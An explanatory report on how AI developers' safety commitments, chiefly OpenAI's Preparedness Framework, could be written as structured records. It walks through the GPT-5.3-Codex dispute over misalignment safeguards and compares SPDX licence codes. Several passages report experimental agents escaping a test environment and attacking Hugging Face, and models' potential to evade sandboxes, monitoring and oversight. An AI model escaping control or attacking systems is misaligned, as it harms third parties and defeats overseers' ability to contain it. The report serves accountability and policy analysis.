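# A shared structured vocabulary for AI developers' safety commitments

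## What AI developers promise, and what a structured vocabulary would change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes in its own prose, so the frameworks also differ in their terms, their layout and how binding their wording is, from "must" down to "may". A structured vocabulary would be an agreed set of fields and defined values for stating the same promises, so that a person or a program could compare them across companies. Other fields have tried this with software licences, privacy policies and food labels, and their experience is probably the best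 guide to how it would go for AI.

### If-then commitments

The typical promise in a framework is an if-then commitment, which requires safeguard Y to be in place if a model can do X. One of the clearest examples is OpenAI's promise on biological and chemical weapons, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI sets a "High" capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it does not deploy models that "reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.

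The commitment has a trigger (the model reaches the threshold), somebody who has to act (OpenAI) and a required action (hold back release until the safeguards are good enough). This form is appealing because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if it does.

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and offered them as a first step that companies could take by themselves. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month, September 2023, and credited ARC Evals with originating the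 approach. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely following the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* described each level as having an "if-then structure".

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments took up the idea and secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to publish a safety framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later.

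Twelve developers have now published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number more than doubled in 2025. The growth seems to have stopped since then, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Eight of the twenty signatories are not among these twelve. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them with nothing published, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

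### Four degrees of structure

A promise can have more or less structure, and the OpenAI one shows what each step adds.

OpenAI wrote its framework in free prose. The rule about deployment is on pages 3–4 and the definition of "High" for biology is on page 5, so a reader has to find both passages and combine them.

A common table of contents would standardize where developers put each commitment, but not how they word it. If every developer used the same five headings (risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance), OpenAI's definition of "High" would go under thresholds and its refusal to deploy under mitigation. Someone reading twelve frameworks would know where to find each commitment, but would still have to interpret twelve different wordings.

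With fields and defined values, somebody has to take the sentence apart and choose from a list:

| Field | Value for OpenAI's promise | Other values the list might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | the developer | an outside auditor |
| Risk area | biological and chemical weapons | cyberattack; automated AI research |
| Trigger | model can help novices create a known threat | model can help experts create a new threat |
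| What follows | no deployment until safeguards suffice | stop development; notify a regulator |
| Firmness | must | will; aims to; may |

The choices are not always obvious. OpenAI wrote "do not deploy" without "must", so the vocabulary needs a rule for plain statements of practice. Zhu, who sorted 710 commitments from successive versions of frameworks, counted such statements as the firmest kind, reasoning that the present tense in a policy document expresses a standing commitment. Another coder could reasonably have rated them as less firm.

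A machine-readable record holds the same content in a form that lets software pick out each field and value without interpreting prose. This one is invented, and its codes belong to no existing standard:

```
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-0001",
  "developer": "OpenAI",
  "source": "Preparedness Framework, Version 2",
  "risk_area": "bio-chem",
  "trigger": "novice-help-known-threat",
  "action": "withhold-deployment",
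  "until": "risk-sufficiently-minimised",
  "firmness": "must"
}
```

If every developer published records like this, a program could list the companies that hold back deployment when a model can help novices. It could also reject a record with an empty trigger. But it could not determine how much is sufficient, because the code on the "until" line is as vague as the phrase it replaces.

### Where the existing templates fall

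The industry's own template lists the topics a safety framework should cover. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, supplied the five headings above, with a few sub-components under each. The Forum calls them a preliminary consensus among its member firms. Under mitigation, for example, a framework should include a commitment to pause development or public deployment if the remaining risk is too high. The Forum lets each firm decide what level of risk is too high and how to word the commitment.

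METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes somewhat further. It is a model document for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Much of it is also headings, prose and placeholders, but its section on risk tiers pairs each tier with required safeguards and sorts most of those by whether they apply before the model is developed, used internally or released. One tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to verify the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for criminal use. That is close to a form with fields for trigger, stage and safeguard. It stops short of defined values, because METR tells developers they can substitute their own tiers and safeguards,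 so two companies that followed the example faithfully could still make promises that don't match. It belongs with the common tables of contents, at the more structured end.

Fields with defined values exist for these documents, but outsiders added them after publication. Zhu's codebook, for example, checks each commitment for changes in scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure and consequence. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the status line for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the Seoul commitments as proposed by a private-sector company but "not yet enacted". That status makes sense for a bill, but a voluntary pledge is never enacted, and the companies had already agreed to this one. A fixed list of values misleads when applied to a document that its designers did not have in mind.

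Researchers have proposed fully machine-readable formats for related purposes. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to carry a structured file that reports bias, energy use and data sources. They say most existing AI labels are written for human readers and lack a standard schema. *Policy Cards* (2025) sets out a schema for deployed AI agents in which each obligation links to a field for evidence. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) describes prototypes that turn regulatory obligations into checks that software can run, and reports a 24-run trial on a system that allocates supercomputer resources. All three formats are for systems already built and running. None is designed to record developers' promises, which often concern models that do not exist yet.

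As of early December 2026, no developer or standards body appears to have adopted a machine-readable format for safety commitments, and there is little sign that any is moving towards one. This is hard to confirm, and some official reporting template may come closer than the public proposals do. The briefs in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* dated February 2025 to July 2026 cover thresholds, biosafety, security and incident reporting, and none of their titles mentions a data format.

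New pledges are also general statements. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, and that the French group CeSIA criticised it as lacking teeth. The call promises shutdown mechanisms. On 4 December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* described another set of pledges, made up of ten principles, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

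Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that its model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves. The new body could host a shared format, but it is unclear whether it will address the wording of frameworks.

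### Easier to compare, track or enforce

Someone who favours a structured vocabulary might be claiming that it would make promises easier to compare, track or enforce. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false.

Comparison depends on whether two developers mean the same thing by the same value. Microsoft's 2025 framework also had a "High" level for weapons, which a model reached if it gave meaningful help with a known threat to a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a STEM education. A model reached "Critical" if it significantly lowered the barriers for a "low-skilled" person. Neither company's definition settles whether OpenAI's novice is medium-skilled or low-skilled, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's "High" matches Microsoft's "High" or its "Critical". With a shared vocabulary, the two companies would have to pick the same category or visibly different ones.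 They might also be tempted to pick the nearest category, which would hide a real difference.

Tracking a promise means noticing when it changes and finding out whether the developer kept it. Noticing changes is already a problem. METR's *Published company policies* shows Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the ninth version since September 2023. An identifier, a short fixed code that stands for one exact text, could make a changed promise easier to spot. To find out whether the developer kept a promise, somebody still has to get evidence from inside the company, because a record of the promise only shows what to check.

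Enforcement requires a party with the power to penalize a developer, and a file format doesn't create one. At most, a structured record could leave less room to argue about what the developer promised. That helps where a law already requires the developer to keep the promise, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it helps much less where the framework is purely voluntary. A record also can't supply content that a developer left out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five leading developers have published fuller frameworks, which still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. In a structured record, these gaps would at least be visible as empty fields.

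How useful structured records would be depends on who is reading them. Regulators have the most direct use for them. The EU's AI Office already receives framework updates from the companies that signed its code of practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. Auditors need commitments stated precisely enough to check conduct against. Researchers would save a great deal of labour. Scoring twelve frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) took 780 judgements, each with its own rationale. Journalists mostly want to know, on the day a new version of a framework comes out, whether the company has gone back on a commitment.

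Customers are harder to predict. Few people will look up a chatbot's safety record before using it, but a bank or a government department could write a requirement into a contract. Wasi and colleagues note that the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, spread in the United States through an executive order and procurement rules.

Developers may read their rivals' commitments more closely than anyone else does. A company deciding whether to accept an expensive safeguard wants to know whether its competitors have accepted it, and at present has to work that out from their prose. Clear records could reassure the company that it would not be alone, but they could also show that all its competitors have promised less.

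## Turning a sentence of policy into a structured record

Converting a framework into structured records starts with deciding where one promise ends and the next begins. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a good test, because one row of one table in it has been in dispute since February 2026. The row covers models that reach High capability in cybersecurity, and it lists four responses:

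- security controls, such as protection against theft of the model
- safeguards against misuse, for models that OpenAI releases to outsiders
- safeguards against misalignment (the model working against its developers' intentions), for models that OpenAI uses widely inside the company
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence

### Splitting the text into single commitments

Each promised response needs its own record, because OpenAI could carry out one and not another. For example, it could filter customers' requests carefully but leave the model unsupervised on OpenAI's own computers.

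The same test shows when to keep a sentence whole. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Both set off the same four responses, so they belong in one trigger.

Splitting can also lose information that appears elsewhere in the document. The biology row requires misuse safeguards "before" external deployment, but the cybersecurity row requires them "for" external deployment, which on its own sets no clear deadline. The deadline is in a later passage, which requires every system that reaches High to have sufficient safeguards before deployment.

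OpenAI also has an exception that covers all its thresholds. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It can do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. A record without this exception would make the promise look firmer than it is. Whoever writes the records therefore has to read the whole document and attach each general rule to every commitment it affects.

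Some promises remain vague even when every field of the record is filled in. For example, almost any contribution to cyberdefence would satisfy the fourth response, so its record could be complete and still give an auditor nothing to check.

### Ten fields and their values

The ten fields below are an illustration that would fit OpenAI's framework and most other if-then commitments.

| Field | What it holds | Permitted values |
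|---|---|---|
| Bound party | the legal entity that has to act | a registered company name |
| Trigger | the conditions that bring the commitment into force | capability threshold; stage of use; incident; date; always in force (joined by "all of" or "any of") |
| Required action | what the bound party has to do or refrain from | apply a named safeguard; withhold release; halt development; run a test; publish; notify |
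| Models covered | the models to which the commitment applies | released models; internal models; models in development; modified versions of earlier models |
| Deadline | the latest point at which the party can act | before development; before internal use; before release; within a number of days |
| Firmness | how binding the wording is | must; will; aims to; may |
| Exceptions | circumstances that release the party | a rival's conduct; a legal duty; an emergency; other |
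| Evidence | what the party has to publish | full report; summary; bare statement of compliance |
| Who decides | who judges whether the conditions hold | staff committee; executives; board; outside auditor; regulator |
| Version | the exact text behind the record | document title, version number and date |

Most fields also need two extra values. "None stated" would mean the developer left the matter out, and "unclear" would mean the text supports more than one answer. Without "unclear", a coder has to pick one meaning for an ambiguous sentence, and everyone who later uses the record relies on that choice without knowing it.

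A brand name isn't always enough to fill in the bound-party field. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over OpenAI's conduct named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whereas the framework uses only "we".

The "Who decides" field may need several entries. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A record that listed only the advisory group would wrongly suggest that safety staff have the last word.

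The version field has to include the document's name as well as its version number, because OpenAI now has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) announced the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and said it shows how the company's practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework stays in force as the foundation. OpenAI acknowledges in the new document that the two overlap in some areas.

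With the fields filled in, the misalignment commitment from the cybersecurity row might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-0002",
  "bound_party": "OpenAI",
  "trigger": {
    "all_of": ["cyber-high", "large-scale-internal-use"]
  },
  "action": "apply-safeguard: misalignment-high",
  "models": ["released", "internal"],
  "deadline": "before-internal-use",
  "firmness": "must",
  "exceptions": ["rival-without-safeguards"],
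  "evidence": "summary",
  "decides": {
    "recommends": "staff-committee",
    "final": "executives",
    "oversees": "board"
  },
  "version": "Preparedness Framework, v2, 2025-04-15"
}
```

OpenAI would object to the trigger because it thinks the list should have a third condition. In February 2026, that condition became central to a dispute over whether the company had broken the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

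OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes and runs code over long tasks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

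The clause in the table's safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment". In the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, OpenAI wrote that such a model could get around sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

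OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant that the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy.

Four letters are enough to write down both readings:

- H: OpenAI treats the model as High in cybersecurity
- D: OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale
- A: the model has long-range autonomy
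- S: OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards in place

The Midas Project's reading is **if H and D, then S**. OpenAI's reading is **if H and D and A, then S**.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, H was true by OpenAI's own decision. D was very probably true, because OpenAI described a large-scale system that monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, and its defence didn't depend on D being false. So on the Midas Project's reading, the safeguards were required.

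On OpenAI's reading, everything depends on A, and the evidence about A was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when Irregular, a security lab, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on those substitutes and that internal experts agreed.

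The most accurate value for A was therefore "unknown", which ordinary true-or-false logic can't handle. A common solution is three-valued logic. A statement joined by "and" is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and unknown otherwise. With H and D both true, the two readings come out as follows:

| | A is false | A is unknown | A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's reading | safeguards required | safeguards required | safeguards required |
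| OpenAI's reading | not required | undetermined | safeguards required |

OpenAI got from "undetermined" to "not required" by treating the model as lacking autonomy because evidence of it was missing. With H, however, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but applied the rating because it could not rule that out. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the same way, both readings would have required the safeguards. A good trigger field would therefore also need a rule for unknowns, which the framework doesn't spell out for this clause.

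If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact. In the system card, it admitted that this monitoring would not be enough for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

The text better supports The Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put its requirements in one column and its reasons in another, and long-range autonomy appears only in the second. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

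OpenAI's claim of ambiguity does have some basis. In April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the same safeguards, with a footnote explaining the doubt. A separate table in the framework lists a misalignment report for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any tracked area, but only as a "potential response".

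The framework also supports a reading that neither side put forward in these exchanges, in which H and D trigger the commitment and OpenAI can then satisfy it by showing that the model isn't autonomous. OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments that could show a model is safe from misalignment. Under this reading, OpenAI would have had to show that a model it advertised for long-running tasks could not act autonomously, and a lack of evidence that it could would not have been enough.

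A structured record would have made OpenAI choose a meaning when it wrote the framework in April 2025, because A has to be either in the trigger or out of it. The record could not have settled which meaning the company intended. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

### What happened afterwards

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have ruled on the February allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan at the time that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

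OpenAI kept to its interpretation in April, when its *GPT-5.5 System Card* again reported no evidence of the long-range autonomy a model would need to sabotage internal research or copy itself out of the company. The card based this finding on substitute tests and on the model's limited ability to stay coherent and pursue a goal during internal use.

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the attorney general's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. For that model, A looks true, and the two readings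 now lead to the same answer.

Even so, OpenAI might have another defence, because the agents escaped during an evaluation and the clause covers "large-scale internal deployment". Anyone defining fixed values for stage of use would have to decide in advance whether a test run counts as deployment.

OpenAI had promised in February to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, repeated that the framework would change and disclosed that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools.

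A second dispute arose in September over the newer framework. In that framework, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, and again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. This allegation is much easier to evaluate than the February one because the trigger is a new model, the action is to assign a tier, and anyone can look for the tier in the published report.

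California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the complaint's title page cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so a court may eventually have to decide what some of them meant. A ruling could clarify how to fill in a field for those policies, but it would be slow to arrive.

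### When the trigger contains an "or"

If OpenAI's clause had required safeguards for any widely used internal model with High cyber capability *or* long-range autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex would have met the condition through its cyber rating alone. A statement joined by "or" is true if any part is true, even if the other parts are unknown, so the argument about autonomy would have been irrelevant.

Anthropic's framework has a trigger of this kind. One of its thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI development, applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

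The outcome depends entirely on the operator:

| Trigger | Speed-up observed | Speed-up expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| observed **or** expected | not relied on | yes | threshold met |
| observed **and** expected | not relied on | yes | not shown to be met |
| observed only | not relied on | yes | not shown to be met |

Anthropic's "or" brings the commitment into force earlier, which is useful if safeguards take months to build. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, and a company that wanted to delay could forecast slower progress. A record should therefore state whether the developer observed each condition, expected it, or could not rule it out. OpenAI based its High rating on the last of these.

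OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also has two branches. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading of the threshold, but he acknowledged that the exploits might not cover all severity levels. That doubt affects only the first branch. If Hugging Face was a well-defended target and the strategy was new, the second branch alone would have put the models at Critical. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether they met the threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said Astra was the first model the company had placed at Critical,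 for reasons that match the first branch.

A coder also has to notice when a list may be incomplete. OpenAI introduces the two routes to High with "including", so a model could in principle qualify in some other way. An "any of" record with only those two entries would narrow the promise, so it needs a third entry for other routes. Software licence expressions already combine codes with AND and OR, but those codes refer to known texts, whereas these triggers depend on facts about a model that may be uncertain.

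### Languages that could carry the records

Several existing formats could hold parts of such a record. One is the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard since 2018. ODRL, designed mainly for licences on digital content, expresses permissions, prohibitions and duties. Writers can join a rule's conditions with "and" or "or", so ODRL could express either reading of OpenAI's clause.

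ODRL has no terms for AI capabilities, although users can add their own in a "profile." It is harder to record how firm a commitment is. "Must" translates into a duty, but "aims to" has no obvious equivalent, and "may" is misleading. "We may pause training" means that the company hasn't promised to pause, but in ODRL it would look like a permission, which the company never needed.

LegalRuleML, a standard for legal rules from the industry body OASIS, is a closer fit. It can represent obligations, exceptions that override general rules, links to the source text, and penalties for breach. It can also record alternative interpretations of the same provision, so a coder could have entered both readings of the cybersecurity row in April 2025 and marked them as unresolved. But LegalRuleML also lacks a vocabulary for AI risks, and writing it well takes someone who understands both law and formal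 logic, which is a lot to ask of a company that can publish a PDF instead.

Other projects have the opposite strengths. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, maintained by a World Wide Web Consortium community group, began with terms for handling personal data and now has an extension for AI systems, their capabilities and their risks. The AI Risk Ontology, which draws on the EU's AI Act and international risk management standards, links an AI system to the sources of its risks, their possible consequences and the controls against them. AI Cards put similar information into a summary for people and a matching file for software.

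These vocabularies could supply agreed terms for a record's fields. But they are mainly designed to describe a particular system and its use, as in "this system has control X". A conditional commitment, such as "any future system that can do Y will have control X", also needs a rule language that uses the vocabulary's terms.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a schema for documenting safety tests. It includes a unique identifier, the hazards covered, the test data, the scoring procedure and a revision history. It doesn't require anyone to act on a result. Its best use here would be to define what goes into a trigger. OpenAI relied on three tests to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex might be High: hacking competitions, a set of known web vulnerabilities, and simulated networks. The model passed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. If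 the trigger referred to tests documented with this schema, outsiders could at least see which version of each test OpenAI had used.

OpenAI considers excelling on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests leave out active defenders, the clutter of a real network, and other such conditions.

It seems feasible to combine a rule language for the logic, a risk vocabulary for the terms and a test schema for the measurements, but nobody appears to have published a prototype that does this for developers' safety commitments. The closest working products collect text. AGORA, the policy database, has an entry for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the document's first version. ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service, records individual clauses. It keeps one from the GPT-5.5 system card as a separate record, with the original wording and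 a commentary, and links it to similar clauses from other companies. That covers the splitting step, but the trigger is still in prose.

### What the fields can't settle

A precise-looking value can still be impossible to measure. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Those figures would fit easily into a field, but OpenAI promises to minimise the *risk* of such harm before it happens. The definition doesn't set how low that risk must be, and no instrument measures the probability that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe.

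The safeguards have the same problem. In the sample record, the action is to apply misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard. Under that standard, which the 2025 LessWrong post quoted, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a misaligned model escaping human control and causing severe harm. The post pointed out that this would be the right standard for any level of danger.

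Sometimes nobody has a usable definition to put in the field. METR's template framework has concrete tiers for several risks. One tier covers models that succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or that more than double the speed of researchers' work. For harmful manipulation, METR left a placeholder for someone to define a measurable tier, so an accurate record would leave that field blank.

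Actions can be as hard to define as thresholds. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches Critical, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued some of Astra's training and evaluation under stricter security. A field with the value "halt development" is too coarse to determine whether this response met the commitment. The vocabulary would need to separate training, testing and internal use, and to distinguish specifying a safeguard from having it in place.

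Other promises depend on judgement from the start. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This can be reasonable, because the known tests are incomplete and a company that followed them mechanically could miss a danger that its own experts had noticed. OpenAI might also argue that a model is safe because it consistently applies human values in new situations. People have to assess that claim, and a fixed list of permitted entries in a record could not replace their judgement.

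A record can still show who decides whether a commitment applies. OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and when such testing is available and feasible. The record would list OpenAI as both the party bound by the commitment and the party that decides whether its condition is met, so the company could keep the promise without ever arranging an outside test. A program could find every commitment of this kind by comparing those two fields. Someone reading twelve frameworks in prose could easily miss them, because "we will work with third-parties" sounds like a firm commitment.

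## Shared codes and rules for combining them: software licences and company accounts

Many organisations already describe their own documents in shared codes. Software projects use SPDX identifiers to show which licence covers their code, and listed companies attach XBRL tags to the figures in their accounts. An SPDX identifier stands for one fixed text, such as the MIT licence, while an XBRL tag stands for a concept, such as revenue, for which each company supplies its own figure. A vocabulary for safety commitments would need features of both, because developers would have to share some wording and fill in their own thresholds.

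### One code for one text

A software licence sets out what other people may do with a program's code. Permissive licences, such as MIT, allow almost any use as long as the user keeps the licence text and the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. A company that builds GPL code into a closed-source product could face a lawsuit, so it needs to know which licences cover the code it uses.

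Finding out by reading is slow. A project may keep its licence information in many different places, as the Linux Foundation's *SPDX License IDs* (2026) points out, and the texts themselves vary enormously. Wolter, Barcomb and colleagues (2022), in *Open Source License Inconsistencies on GitHub*, mention a collection of 6.5 million unique licence files. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project whose name originally stood for Software Package Data Exchange, lets authors put one line at the top of each file instead:

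```
SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
```

The code refers to an entry in the SPDX License List, which gives the licence's full name, its text and a permanent web address. The list had more than 600 licences by 2024, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024).

To get onto the SPDX list, a licence should be in use on significant projects and at least make the source code available. Its text should also be understandable and stable, which rules out licences still being drafted. SPDX's *How to request a new license or exception* says that three members of the legal team must agree, including at least one lawyer, and that nobody in the wider community can have objected. Two members are enough if Fedora or Debian, two major versions of Linux, already allow the licence and include code under it.

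Anyone holding a licence text then needs a rule for deciding whether it matches the listed one. SPDX requires the same words in the same order, so a text with an added clause does not match. Its matching guidelines ignore differences in capital letters, spacing, bullet style and variant spellings, but not punctuation in general, because punctuation can change the meaning. They also let the copyright holder's name vary. The guidelines ensure that two people who write "BSD-3-Clause" are referring to the same terms, but they do not cover how to interpret those terms.

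Even this modest goal took a lot of work. Lovejoy's *License List 3.0 Released!* (2018) describes how SPDX converted its list to a new format with an automated first pass, after which people checked all 396 licences and exceptions. The number of tags marking optional or variable text rose from 85 to over 6,400. Before the conversion, each toolmaker had to work out how to apply the guidelines, so two tools could disagree about the same text. Fedora's *SPDX License Expressions* notes that the files still don't contain all the matching rules.

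If a licence text isn't on the list, users can invent a code that starts with `LicenseRef-`, such as `LicenseRef-Acme-1`, and supply the text. An invented code has meaning only in the document that defines it, so two companies could use the same code for different texts, or each invent their own code for a text they share.

### Combining the codes

Some programs come under several licences at once, and others offer a choice. SPDX has three words for joining codes:

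- **WITH** attaches an exception to a licence
- **AND** means the user has to comply with both sides
- **OR** lets the user choose a side

A plus sign directly after a code means "this version or any later one". Software applies the plus sign first, then WITH, then AND, then OR, much as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic. For example:

```
GPL-2.0-or-later WITH Bison-exception-2.2 OR BSD-3-Clause AND MIT
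```

1. There is no plus sign, so WITH comes first. It joins the GPL to an extra permission for code that a tool called Bison generates. Call the result A.
2. AND joins BSD-3-Clause and MIT, so anyone relying on this part has to comply with both. Call the result B.
3. OR offers a choice between A and B.

A company that wants to avoid the GPL can therefore choose B and follow the two permissive licences. Parentheses would change the outcome:

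```
(GPL-2.0-or-later WITH Bison-exception-2.2 OR BSD-3-Clause) AND MIT
```

Now the user chooses between the GPL and BSD, and has to comply with MIT either way.

A fixed order would be useful for safety commitments too. Suppose a developer promised safeguards for models with "High cyber capability or long-range autonomy and large-scale internal use". The English doesn't make clear whether a model with High cyber capability needs the safeguards before the company uses it widely. Under SPDX's order, it does, because AND joins only the last two conditions.

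WITH could also save some repetition. A coder could write OpenAI's exception for a rival's conduct once, give it a code and attach it to each commitment.

SPDX also has two codes for missing information. NONE means there is no licence, and NOASSERTION means that whoever filled in the record makes no claim about the licence. These are close to the "none stated" and "unclear" values that a record of a safety commitment needs.

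### How GPL-2.0 came to mean two things

A code for one exact licence text can still be ambiguous. A developer who releases a program under version 2 of the GPL can allow use under version 2 only, or under version 2 "or any later version". The licence text is the same in both cases, and the developer states the choice in a notice at the start of each source file.

The choice between "this version only" and "this version or later" matters when somebody combines two programs. Each version of the GPL requires modified programs to stay under that version, so nobody can merge code under version 2 only with code under version 3 only. If the first program allows later versions, the two can be combined under version 3. Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, explained this in the GNU Project's *For Clarity's Sake, Please Don't Say “Licensed under GNU GPL 2”!*. He also complained that sites like GitHub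 invited developers to pick "GPL 2" without asking about later versions, which left thousands of programs with unclear terms.

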